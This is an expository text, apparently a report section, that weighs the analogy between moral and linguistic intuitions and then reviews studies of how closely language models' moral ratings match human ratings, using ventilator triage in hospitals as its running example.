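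This is good evidence that many people cannot justify the contrast between their verdicts, but weaker evidence that a hidden principle produced it. Prinz points out that people may be using simple rules they are aware of, such as "killing is terrible" and "letting someone die is bad". They might have trouble explaining their answers because they have never decided how to weigh the rules against each other.

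The philosopher Ron Mallon, in another commentary on Hauser and colleagues, distinguishes finding principles that fit people's verdicts from describing the mental processes that produce them. The principle of double effect might fit the verdicts without correctly describing the processes. Mallon borrows an example from Shaun Nichols, who suggests that one mental system might compare the numbers of lives while another reacts against intended harm. Together they could produce the verdicts that double effect predicts, although neither contains the principle.

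Hospitals trying to forecast residents' verdicts would need only the first project to succeed. But principles that fit the cases already tested may fail on new ones if a different process produced the verdicts. If Nichols is right, for example, a vivid description of one patient might strengthen the objection to harm and change people's answers, even if the means and side effects stayed the same. The hospitals would therefore have to test the principles on cases that weren't used to find them.

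### What varies and what people learn

The linguistic analogy is compatible with moral disagreement, since languages differ too. Chomsky proposed that all languages share certain principles but differ in how they set a limited number of options, called parameters. Hauser and colleagues suggest that moral principles have parameters too. For instance, every culture generally forbids killing, but cultures differ over the exceptions.

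Their own results show more agreement than variation. They divided their respondents by country, religion, age, sex, ethnicity and education, and every group rated Denise's act as more permissible than Frank's, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance among the 16 Irish respondents. The difference between Ned and Oscar is much smaller and takes a larger sample to detect, so they could check it in far fewer groups. In a related study, Frank Marlowe questioned the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, replacing the trolley with stampeding elephants. His preliminary results suggested that the Hadza judged the cases as Western internet users did and also had trouble explaining why.

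Prinz objects that everyone who took part on the website knew English and used a computer, and that Hauser and colleagues did not give percentages for each country. Denise's act could get more approval than Frank's in two countries even if the percentage approving of each act differed greatly between the countries.

Later research found this pattern. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used three trolley cases like Denise's, Ned's and Frank's. In every country, people found the case like Denise's most acceptable and the one like Frank's least acceptable, but the level of approval varied considerably between countries. The shared ranking may therefore reflect something common to human minds, but it would not by itself show hospitals whether most of their residents accept a particular rule.

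Cultures also differ in how much importance they give to intention, on which the analysis of Ned and Oscar depends. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten took some account of intentions or mitigating circumstances, but how much these mattered, and for which kinds of wrongdoing, varied widely. Most of the wrongs studied were ordinary ones such as theft and physical harm, so the results do not directly test double effect, but they suggest that principles drawn from Western respondents may predict other people's verdicts poorly.

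Parameters probably cannot explain such differences. Prinz notes that cultures differ in whom they permit people to harm, whether animals, children, criminals, women, outsiders or aggressors, and in how much harm they tolerate, from brief pain to death. This variation looks more like an open-ended list than a few parameter settings. And the disagreement between people who want the state to help the poor and people who want the market to decide does not seem to come from different settings of a single principle. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob, in *Universal moral grammar: a critical appraisal* (2007), also doubt that parameters can explain moral diversity.

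Hauser and colleagues have a partial answer. Their analogy does not depend on parameters, and some parts of a language, such as the sounds it uses for particular meanings, vary without obvious limit. The rules about whom a culture allows its members to harm could vary as vocabulary does, while cultures share a grammar of intention and harm. But this answer makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any variation they find to vocabulary.

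Mikhail argues that children's moral knowledge goes beyond what they could have learned from experience, as Chomsky had argued about grammar. For example, nobody teaches children that it is worse to push a man off a bridge than to divert a trolley towards him. Prinz replies that children could extend what they learn from ordinary cases. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, but they scold and punish children for hurting people. A child who loses her parents' affection after hitting someone feels sad, and comes to feel bad about hitting. She also copies her parents' anger at other people who hit. On this account, she acquires moral rules through ordinary emotion and imitation, without an inborn moral faculty.

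Adults can also take up new values, for instance through religious conversion, apparently without the difficulty they have learning a new language. This is a real difference if it holds up, though Prinz acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal.

*Elements of Moral Cognition* quotes Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century legal philosopher, who observed that people absorb moral maxims so early that they cannot remember learning them and take them to be inborn, as they do with their mother tongue. An intuition can therefore seem natural and immediate even if a person learned it from their community. Moral intuitions are variable and culturally acquired, but this does not distinguish them from intuitions about English.

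### Whether a theory can change an intuition

Thomas Nagel made a more serious objection in a 1973 review of Rawls's book. He argued that native speakers' intuitions are decisive about grammar, because whatever native speakers agree on is English. But an act that ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong. A convincing moral theory can therefore change people's moral intuitions, whereas a linguistic theory has to explain the intuitions speakers already have.

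An example by James Rachels, which Hauser and colleagues retell, shows how reasoning might change moral intuitions. The American Medical Association allowed doctors to withdraw life support from a dying patient but not to give a lethal overdose. Rachels imagined a man who wants his young relative's inheritance. In one version the man drowns the boy in the bath, and in the other he lets the boy drown. Most people think the man is about equally bad in both. Someone who concludes from this that killing is no worse in itself than letting die may then see the two ways of ending a patient's life differently. Linguists, by contrast, can study the rules of English for decades and still hear sentences much as other speakers do.

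Mikhail's answer to Nagel relies on the distinction between competence and performance. Linguists do not treat every intuition as decisive. They overrule most speakers, for example, on the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. Rawls likewise wanted moral theory to start from what he called considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people make these when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the result. A resident who sets aside her first verdict on the ventilator because she was thinking of her own grandfather is doing something like what the linguist does.

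This answer shows that intuitions are fallible evidence in both fields, but it does not fully address Nagel's point. A person may be calm, informed and disinterested, judge that killing a patient is worse than letting him die, and then give up that judgement because of an argument. She has come to think that the error came from her moral competence itself, if she has one, and not from fatigue or self-interest. A linguist could not sensibly tell English speakers that their competence in English is mistaken.

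Rawls wrote that people may want to revise their considered judgements once they know the principles behind them, even if the principles fit those judgements perfectly. He thought that learning a linguistic theory might also affect someone's sense of grammar, but he did not expect a large change. Hauser and colleagues have a "strong hunch" that people who learn their own moral principles will change how they behave, and they call this perhaps the most significant difference between morality and language. They present no measurements of the effect. The Canadians who came to favour a lottery after a week's reflection are a small piece of evidence that discussion can change moral verdicts, although their immediate reactions to particular patients may have stayed the same.

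### Observations and commitments

Rawls's method for revising moral judgements leads to a further difference. It aims at reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their principles and considered judgements to each other until they cohere. Suppose a resident thinks that a patient of 25 should get the last ventilator before a patient of 70, and she adopts the principle that the younger patient always has priority. She then notices that this principle would favour a patient of 39 over one of 40, which seems absurd to her. She could limit the principle to large differences in age, or decide that age should not count at all and withdraw her first verdict. She reaches equilibrium when she no longer wants to change her principles or her verdicts.

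The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, people look for principles that match their initial judgements and make only minor corrections. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what they know from other subjects, and they may end up with very different views. The narrow form is closer to what linguists do when they describe a language, because linguists ask speakers how sentences sound to them without first asking them to consider arguments for a different grammar.

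Ronald Dworkin was one of the few early readers who welcomed Rawls's analogy. According to *Elements of Moral Cognition*, he found the related idea that Rawls's conditions for choosing principles of justice are part of people's moral capacity "exciting, if imprecise". But his 1973 essay "The Original Position" gives a reason to treat moral intuitions differently from linguistic ones. Dworkin contrasts two ways of understanding moral intuitions. They could be like observations of a moral reality that exists independently of anyone's theory, or they could be commitments from which people try to build a coherent set of principles to live by.

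The contrast shows up when two intuitions conflict. An astronomer who trusts two observations can keep both, even if no current theory reconciles them, and hope for a better theory. But if a hospital board favours the younger patient on Monday and draws lots on Tuesday, and can offer no principle that distinguishes the cases, the families can fairly complain. The board has to find a principle that covers both decisions or change one of them. Dworkin thought the second view made better sense of reflective equilibrium, because it explains why people may give up a sincere intuition for the sake of coherence.

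Mikhail replies by distinguishing I-morality from E-morality, terms modelled on Chomsky's I-language and E-language. I-morality is the system in a person's mind that produces her moral judgements. E-morality is a moral code considered apart from any mind, such as the customs of a society. The distinction allows for a view that Dworkin's contrast leaves out, in which intuitions are observations of the person's own mental system rather than of an independent moral reality. If her intuitions conflict, a scientist can record the conflict as a fact about that system and try to explain it.

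This is a good reply if the aim is to describe how people judge, but the hospital board still needs a consistent policy. Value elicitation involves both tasks. A researcher who surveys the residents should report their conflicting intuitions unchanged, because making them coherent would misrepresent the residents. Those who later write the rule must resolve the conflict, and they may reasonably ask residents which verdicts they would give up.

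### Whether a whole community can be wrong

Nagel's remark about what ordinary people condemn points to the sharpest difference between moral and linguistic intuitions. If everyone in a society, including the people it enslaves, calmly approved of slavery, many people would say that the whole society was wrong. But if everyone in Leeds came to use "themselves" for one person, nobody could sensibly say that Leeds was wrong about the grammar of its own dialect, because the speakers' practice makes the usage correct there. Prinz makes the related observation that nations do not go to war to wipe out people who put nouns before adjectives, but people on both sides of a moral conflict typically think that only their own values are acceptable.

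Speakers can all be fooled by a grammatical illusion, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", but they correct the mistake using their own understanding of English. A critic of slavery, by contrast, can argue that the standards a slave-owning society accepts are wrong.

Hauser and colleagues could accept all of this, since they present the analogy as an account of how people judge, not of what is right. Understood this way, moral and linguistic intuitions are both evidence about the minds of the people who have them. But speakers' linguistic intuitions also have authority over what is correct in their language. Giving a community's moral intuitions the same authority over what is right would require a further argument that morality depends on the community in a similar way.

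Moral relativists offer such an argument. They hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to some moral framework, such as a society's accepted norms. On a simple version of this view, a society that approves of slavery after full reflection breaks no standard that applies to it, just as the people of Leeds break no rule of their own dialect. Harman and Prinz, two of the main figures in the debate about the linguistic analogy, have defended forms of relativism.

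Even a relativist can say that some of a community's verdicts are mistaken, because its members may have the facts wrong or apply their norms inconsistently. They might, for example, oppose ventilating older patients because they falsely believe that none of them recover. But if the residents know the facts and apply their norms consistently, a simple relativist who takes the city's norms as the standard will say that the rule they agree on is right for their city. Someone who rejects relativism can accept that the survey accurately records what the residents think and still ask whether the rule is fair to the patient who does not get the ventilator.

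## Agreement between model ratings and average human ratings

The simplest way to test whether a model's moral judgements resemble people's is to have both rate the same situations and compare the ratings, and much of the research does this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and warn that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios.

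### The 2023 study

The debate started with a comparison in a 2023 review by Dillion and colleagues. They took moral scenarios that people had already rated for five psychology papers. The scenarios ranged from shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking space to pulling a person out of the path of a car. They compared the human ratings with those of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5.

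The prompt contained an instruction, some example scenarios with ratings, and a new scenario for the model to rate. The examples came from sixteen scenarios that the researchers had set aside, and they showed the model how to use the scale, which ran from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The model's ratings of the other 464 scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. In the one set of scenarios where the researchers could separate participants by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group. The researchers had doubted beforehand that a language model could do this.

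Psychologists had published some of the scenarios as early as 2015, so the model might have been repeating ratings it had seen in training. The researchers gave it the beginning of a scenario and, because its continuation differed from the original text, concluded that it had not memorised the scenarios. This check can detect word-for-word memory, but it cannot rule out that the model had learned something from papers that discuss the scenarios. New scenarios provide better evidence. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the moral content of 72 of the old scenarios. On these, the ratings of four models correlated with people's at between 0.89 and 0.95, slightly below the 0.97 to 0.98 they reached on the originals.

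Dillion and her co-workers called the 2023 result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious from a description, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. The model's ratings matched people's less closely when moral considerations conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, perhaps because the case sets loyalty against good sportsmanship. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers recommended that psychologists let a model's answers shift their expectations only slightly.

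### Why correlation is not agreement

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. If h is the average human rating of a situation and m is the model's rating, the correlation r is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

where h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all the situations, and the sums run over the situations. The formula subtracts each set's own average and divides by each set's own spread. Someone could therefore add 2 to all the model's ratings, or double them, without changing r at all.

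Suppose people's average ratings of five situations are -2.5, -1, 0, 1 and 2.5, and the model's rating is always 1.4 times the human average plus 0.2:

| Human average | Model rating | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| -2.5 | -3.3 | 0.8 |
| -1.0 | -1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The correlation is exactly 1, yet the model misses by 0.6 points on average and by twice that on the best act.

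A researcher who knew the formula could correct these errors by subtracting 0.2 from each model rating and dividing the result by 1.4. A small survey of people might be enough to estimate the two numbers. But the correction would work on a new situation only if the same formula held there.

A model's ratings can also correlate highly with human averages while the model makes serious mistakes about which of two situations people think is worse. Suppose four clear cases have human averages of -3.5, -3, 3 and 3.5, and three contested cases have averages of -0.5, 0 and 0.5. A model rates the clear cases exactly right but reverses the order of the contested ones, rating them 0.5, 0 and -0.5. The correlation is still 0.98, because situations far from the overall mean contribute most to it. A model can therefore score very well on a test made up largely of clear cases and still be no help with contested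 ones.

### Sixty situations and a reply

A paper in *Scientific Reports* by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the average ratings of 940 people with those of text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, according to *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a summary from Grizzard's university, Ohio State. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. The five-situation example shows the same pattern.

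The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different values and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57. Part of this difference arises because an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on a scale, while a single answer is usually a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different, and no formula can correct that. If a model gave six possible ventilator rules the same rating, the hospitals could not recover the residents' order of preference from its answers.

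Dillion and Liu's 2026 study, partly a reply to Grizzard, used 144 scenarios (the 72 originals and the 72 altered versions) and 727 Americans whose age, gender and ethnicity matched the national population. Correlations with the human averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Dillion and Liu also reported each model's mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its ratings and people's. The square root of this error roughly indicates the size of a typical miss, in points on the scale from -4 to 4.

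| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, had the smallest errors. A researcher who chose a model by correlation would have picked GPT-5, whose squared error was nearly twice Qwen's.

Dillion and colleagues argue that statistically significant gaps between a model and people need not matter in practice. They randomly split their human participants into two halves 1,000 times, and the halves' average ratings of a scenario typically differed by 0.23 points. Even this gap was statistically significant every time. The argument is sound, so counting significant gaps is a poor way to measure a model's quality. But the typical misses in the table are at least three times 0.23. The two measures are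 not strictly comparable, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses, but sampling noise alone probably does not explain a difference of that size.

Three of the four models also showed no significant tendency to rate scenarios too high or too low overall. The researchers suggest that newer models may have improved on the ones Grizzard tested. However, the models could still be exaggerating. If a model rates every good act one point too high and every bad act one point too low, the errors cancel and leave no overall tendency.

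### Exaggerated effects

Exaggeration also appears when researchers use models to repeat psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, different groups of people read slightly different versions of a story, and the researchers measure how much the change affects their judgements. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight such studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all now several generations old.

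One study used a story in which the chairman of a company approves a plan that will raise profits. In one version the plan will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. In both, the chairman says he does not care about the environment at all. In the original experiment, 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro differed between the versions in the same direction, but they always said the harm was intentional and never said the help was. The difference between the versions was therefore 100 percentage points for the models, compared with 59 for people, and the models never gave the minority answer to either version.

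Another study concerned hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable after learning that it happened. People judge someone who took a risk as more negligent if the risk turned out badly. The size of such an effect can be expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. The largest Cohen's d among people was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, it ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

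These values are large partly because the models' answers vary less than people's. If people's average answers to two versions of a story differ by one point and their answers have a standard deviation of 2, then d is 0.5. If a model's averages also differ by one point but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, then d is 2.5. In this study, the standard deviation averaged 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. A researcher who used a model to plan an experiment might therefore overestimate the effect and recruit too few people to detect it.

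Agreement also varied by subject. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.96 in a study of when deception is permissible and 0.92 in a study of when someone has broken a rule, but at only 0.68 for judgements about what caused an event and 0.58 for judgements about whether someone had given valid consent. The consent study had only nine averages to compare, so Almeida and colleagues could not rule out that the true correlation was zero.

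The consent study is particularly relevant to medicine. It described people who agreed to a medical procedure, to sex or to let the police in. Some thought carefully before agreeing, some could have done so but did not bother, and some were incapable of it. In the original experiment, participants rated consent as slightly more valid when the person had not bothered to think carefully than when she had, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance when Almeida and colleagues re-analysed the data. The models rated consent as less valid when the person had not bothered. Their answers were closer to the standard view in philosophy, law and medical ethics, which holds that consent is valid only if it is autonomous. The models may have learned this view from textbooks. Professional writing about ventilators is also plentiful, and models may reflect it better than they reflect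 the views of residents who have never read it.

Newer work suggests that later models still exaggerate. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, cite a 2025 replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management, in which models often magnified the effects. The models also reproduced the effect of a single change to a story better than they reproduced interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another.

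### Similar verdicts, different motives

Wu and Dreher's own experiment tests whether a model that matches people's verdicts also matches how they understand the act. It uses a story in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments the colleague did not provide. Dr Bauer keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. Readers rate Dr Bauer's moral character on 16 traits. They also rate how much each of four motives contributed to the decision: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards the colleague. All ratings run from 1 to 6.

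The human ratings came from other researchers' samples of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Dreher gave the same story to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They collected 200 answers from each model for every version of the story, each time telling the model to answer as a person of a particular age and gender, who might or might not be a student.

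The table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud by any route instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the sample of 125.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
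| Helping others | -0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -1.06 | -0.73 | -2.76 | -0.31 | -3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | -0.20 | -0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | -0.38 |

People and models both rated Dr Bauer's moral character higher for reporting the fraud, and both rated reporting as more dutiful than silence. But people rated reporting as no more helpful to others, and as more hostile. Every model rated it as more helpful, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and three of the five rated it as less hostile. Most of the models' ratings therefore missed much of the suspicion that accompanied people's admiration for the whistleblower. The first row also shows that exaggeration depends on the model. The effect on moral character was roughly twice the human effect for GPT-4o, Gemini and gpt-oss-120b, close to it for DeepSeek, and half of it for Llama.

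The correction that worked in the five-situation example, subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number, would not help here. It can shrink a rise of 3.52 points, but it cannot turn a rise into no change, or a fall in hostility into an increase.

Perceived motives were also linked to verdicts differently in people and models. When other motives were equal, people who saw Dr Bauer as one point more hostile rated Dr Bauer's character 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most of the models, this link was weaker or absent, and the difference from people was statistically significant in four of the five. This finding is less secure than the one about helpfulness, because the human link is small and many of the models' ratings were bunched at the top of the scale, leaving too little variation to show a strong link. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of answers gave the maximum score to all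 three questions about duty.

Correlations would have hidden much of this. The models' average ratings of moral character correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation is based on only four pairs of averages, one pair for each version of the story. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it gave almost the same average rating to a Dr Bauer who kept quiet (4.09) and one who went to the newspapers (4.08).

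Wu and Dreher studied only one story and did not preregister their analysis, so the gap might be smaller for other stories. But the rise in helpfulness appeared in all five models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training. If a similar gap exists for triage, a model might correctly predict that residents will think well of a doctor who follows the ventilator rule, but fail to predict how many will suspect her of protecting the hospital's budget.

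### From clear cases to the ventilator

The evidence supports using models to rank clear cases by people's average verdict. A recent model can order acts ranging from stealing a parking space to saving a stranger's life nearly as Americans would on average. This has held for several models and for newly altered scenarios.

The hospitals' question is harder because it concerns a single rule on which residents may be divided. Suppose GPT-5 rates the rule that favours the younger patient at 0.5 on the scale from -4 to 4. If that rating is off by the typical one point, the residents' average could be as low as -0.5 or as high as 1.5, so the hospitals would not know whether residents on average support or oppose the rule.

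The model's error may well be larger than that, because models are less accurate when people disagree. Dillion and Liu's team analysed their 144 scenarios together with 60 from another laboratory. When the standard deviation of people's ratings was one point higher, the models' errors were about 1.04 points larger, or 0.69 after the researchers allowed for how confusing people found the scenario. Some of this increase reflects uncertainty in the human average, which is harder to estimate when answers vary widely. Few of the scenarios can have divided people as much as the ventilator rule might. If half the residents rated the rule at -3 and half at 3, the standard deviation would be 3, whereas the average standard deviation for the team's own 144 scenarios was below 1.4.

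The hospitals could not rely on the model's stated confidence to identify bad estimates, either. The researchers asked three of the models how confident they were in each rating. GPT-5's confidence had almost no relationship with the size of its errors, and GPT-4o-mini tended to be more confident when its errors were larger.

Even a ranking may be unreliable when people's average ratings are close together. In the same 2026 study, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 estimated the average answers to 36 survey questions about family life and gender roles, pooled across 32 countries. Both models were typically off by only about half a point, but their estimates had correlations of just 0.68 and 0.52 with the real averages. The real averages were so close that small errors put many questions in the wrong order. The hospitals might ask a model to rank three rules: a lottery, priority for the young, and first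 come, first served. If residents' average ratings of the three differed by only half a point, a typical error could put the wrong rule first.

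## Whether model judgements follow principles that extend to new cases

A language model's moral judgements are productive only if they are systematic, meaning that they depend on the features of a case that matter and not on how it is described. It isn't enough that the model will give a verdict on any case, since a program that tossed a coin could do the same. Researchers can check whether judgements are systematic by altering a morally relevant feature of a case to see whether the verdict changes (a test of relevant change), and by altering only the wording or layout to see whether the verdict stays the same (a test of irrelevant change).

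Suppose a model favours giving the last ventilator to a patient of 25 over a patient of 70 when each has a 60% chance of survival. Lowering the younger patient's chance to 10% would be a relevant change. Describing the older patient first, or calling the patients "A" and "B" instead of "1" and "2", would be an irrelevant change. A model that always favoured the younger patient would give the same answer however the case was worded, but it would also ignore the patients' chances of survival. A model that chose at random would be as likely to change its answer after an irrelevant change as after a relevant one.

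People disagree about whether some features, such as age, are morally relevant. If the aim is to learn what a group of people thinks, a feature is relevant when changing it changes their considered verdicts. But people also respond to details they would dismiss on reflection, so a model that does the same is not always worse than they are. The most informative studies therefore test people and models on the same changes to a case.

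### A few words changed

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran a test of relevant change on 30 of the scenarios behind the 0.95 correlation that Dillion and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. They kept most of the words in each scenario but greatly changed its meaning. In one, they replaced a single letter so that a person cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him".

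Each of 374 Americans rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR rated both sets. CENTAUR is a version of Llama trained further to simulate human behaviour, using about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. The table shows how average ratings changed for four of the scenarios.

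| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → -0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |

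GPT-4o-mini noticed something about the rats, though it still condemned the traps. In the other three cases its rating hardly moved. Across all 30 scenarios, every model's ratings changed less than people's did, and the models' agreement with people fell sharply:

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
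| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

CENTAUR did no better than the Llama model it came from, so training on millions of human responses did not help here.

Schröder and colleagues had predicted this result from the way models learn. A model learns from strings of words, so it should handle new text that resembles its training text. But it is not guaranteed to treat two sentences differently when they share most of their words and differ in meaning. Such pairs would come up often in hospitals. For example, "Give the ventilator to the patient with the better chance" and "give the ventilator to the patient with the worse chance" differ by one word.

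The drop in correlation somewhat exaggerates the problem. People's average ratings were more than two points from zero for nearly all the original scenarios, but within two points of zero for 28 of the 30 reworded ones. Correlations tend to be lower when the values are closer together. Some of the reworded scenarios were also bizarre, such as someone closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed about them more. But neither point explains why the models' ratings changed so little.

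In Dillion and Liu's 2026 study, by contrast, four models still tracked people's ratings closely after the moral content changed. The four included GPT-4o-mini and a version of GPT-3.5, so newer technology cannot fully explain the better result. The choice of scenarios clearly matters too. Even fairly old models seem to follow many changes in moral content but fail when a familiar sentence takes on an unfamiliar meaning. A high score on one set of altered cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on another.

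### Labels, layout and the word "no"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested how irrelevant changes to a prompt affect a model's judgements. They gave each of four open models 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose who dies. They presented the dilemmas in 16 formats that differed in trivial ways, such as the order of the two options, the punctuation between parts of the prompt, or the labels on the options ("Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)").

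The largest of the four models, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%, Mistral 7B for 0.01%, and Llama 2 7B for none. Random guessing would give consistent answers about 0.003% of the time, so the largest model was not just guessing, but it was too inconsistent for a user to rely on. Changing only the labels from numbers to letters reversed a fifth of its answers.

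Its results for age are especially relevant to the ventilator. Oh and Demberg took about 1,000 dilemmas that isolated age and compared the model's answers from three formats at a time. On average, the three answers were not all the same in 59% of cases, compared with the 75% expected from three coin tosses. When the choice was between people and pets, the figure was 16%.

A preference for a label can also look like a moral value. Oh and Demberg found that, in an earlier study, choosing "Case 1" favoured the old over the young about three times as often as the reverse. Llama 2 tended to choose "Case 1", so it appeared to prefer sparing old people. A hospital that always listed the older patient first could misread a model's answers in the same way.

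All four models are from 2023 or 2024. Oh and Demberg did not test their 16 formats on people. They cite survey research in which people, unlike models, were largely unaffected by typing errors and similar changes, but that research does not show how consistently people would judge these dilemmas.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models directly with people on two other biases. They asked a range of models to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them. In their first study, they compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the other dilemmas, cost-benefit reasoning favoured one choice and a moral rule favoured another, and the models usually endorsed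 doing nothing. People also show this tendency, called omission bias, but less strongly.

The second study in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, with 474 people, found that most models except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should doctors take age into account?" and "Should doctors leave age out of account?" Researchers therefore have to ask the question in both directions. If they ask only whether someone should act, they cannot tell a bias towards "no" from a bias against acting, because both lead to the same answer.

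These results might have arisen because philosophers' dilemmas are strange, so a third study gave 491 people and the models everyday dilemmas. The models showed the same biases again. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people did not show them in these cases.

### Context that moves people too

Some changes are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied three such changes to 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for some benefit, for instance by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. In separate variations, they spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with someone close to the person, such as family.

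Sauter and Schirmer call all three changes morally relevant because psychologists have found that they influence people's judgements. That standard is reasonable for predicting verdicts but less suitable for writing policy. For example, a vivid description of a patient's gasping adds little to what a doctor already knows, and most hospitals forbid a doctor to favour her own sister.

The researchers asked 22 models about each case 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options so that their effects would largely average out. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size:

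| Variation | Shift among people towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Someone close replaces a stranger | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Benefit spelled out | 8.3 points |

Most models had a different order and responded most to the benefit, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships. More importantly, a model that matched people on the plain dilemmas did not necessarily change its verdicts where they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human verdict on 65% of the plain dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was 0.43 for relationships and slightly negative for vivid suffering. With at most 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could be due to chance, so these figures cannot reliably rank the models, but they do show that agreement on a plain dilemma is poor evidence of agreement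 on its variants.

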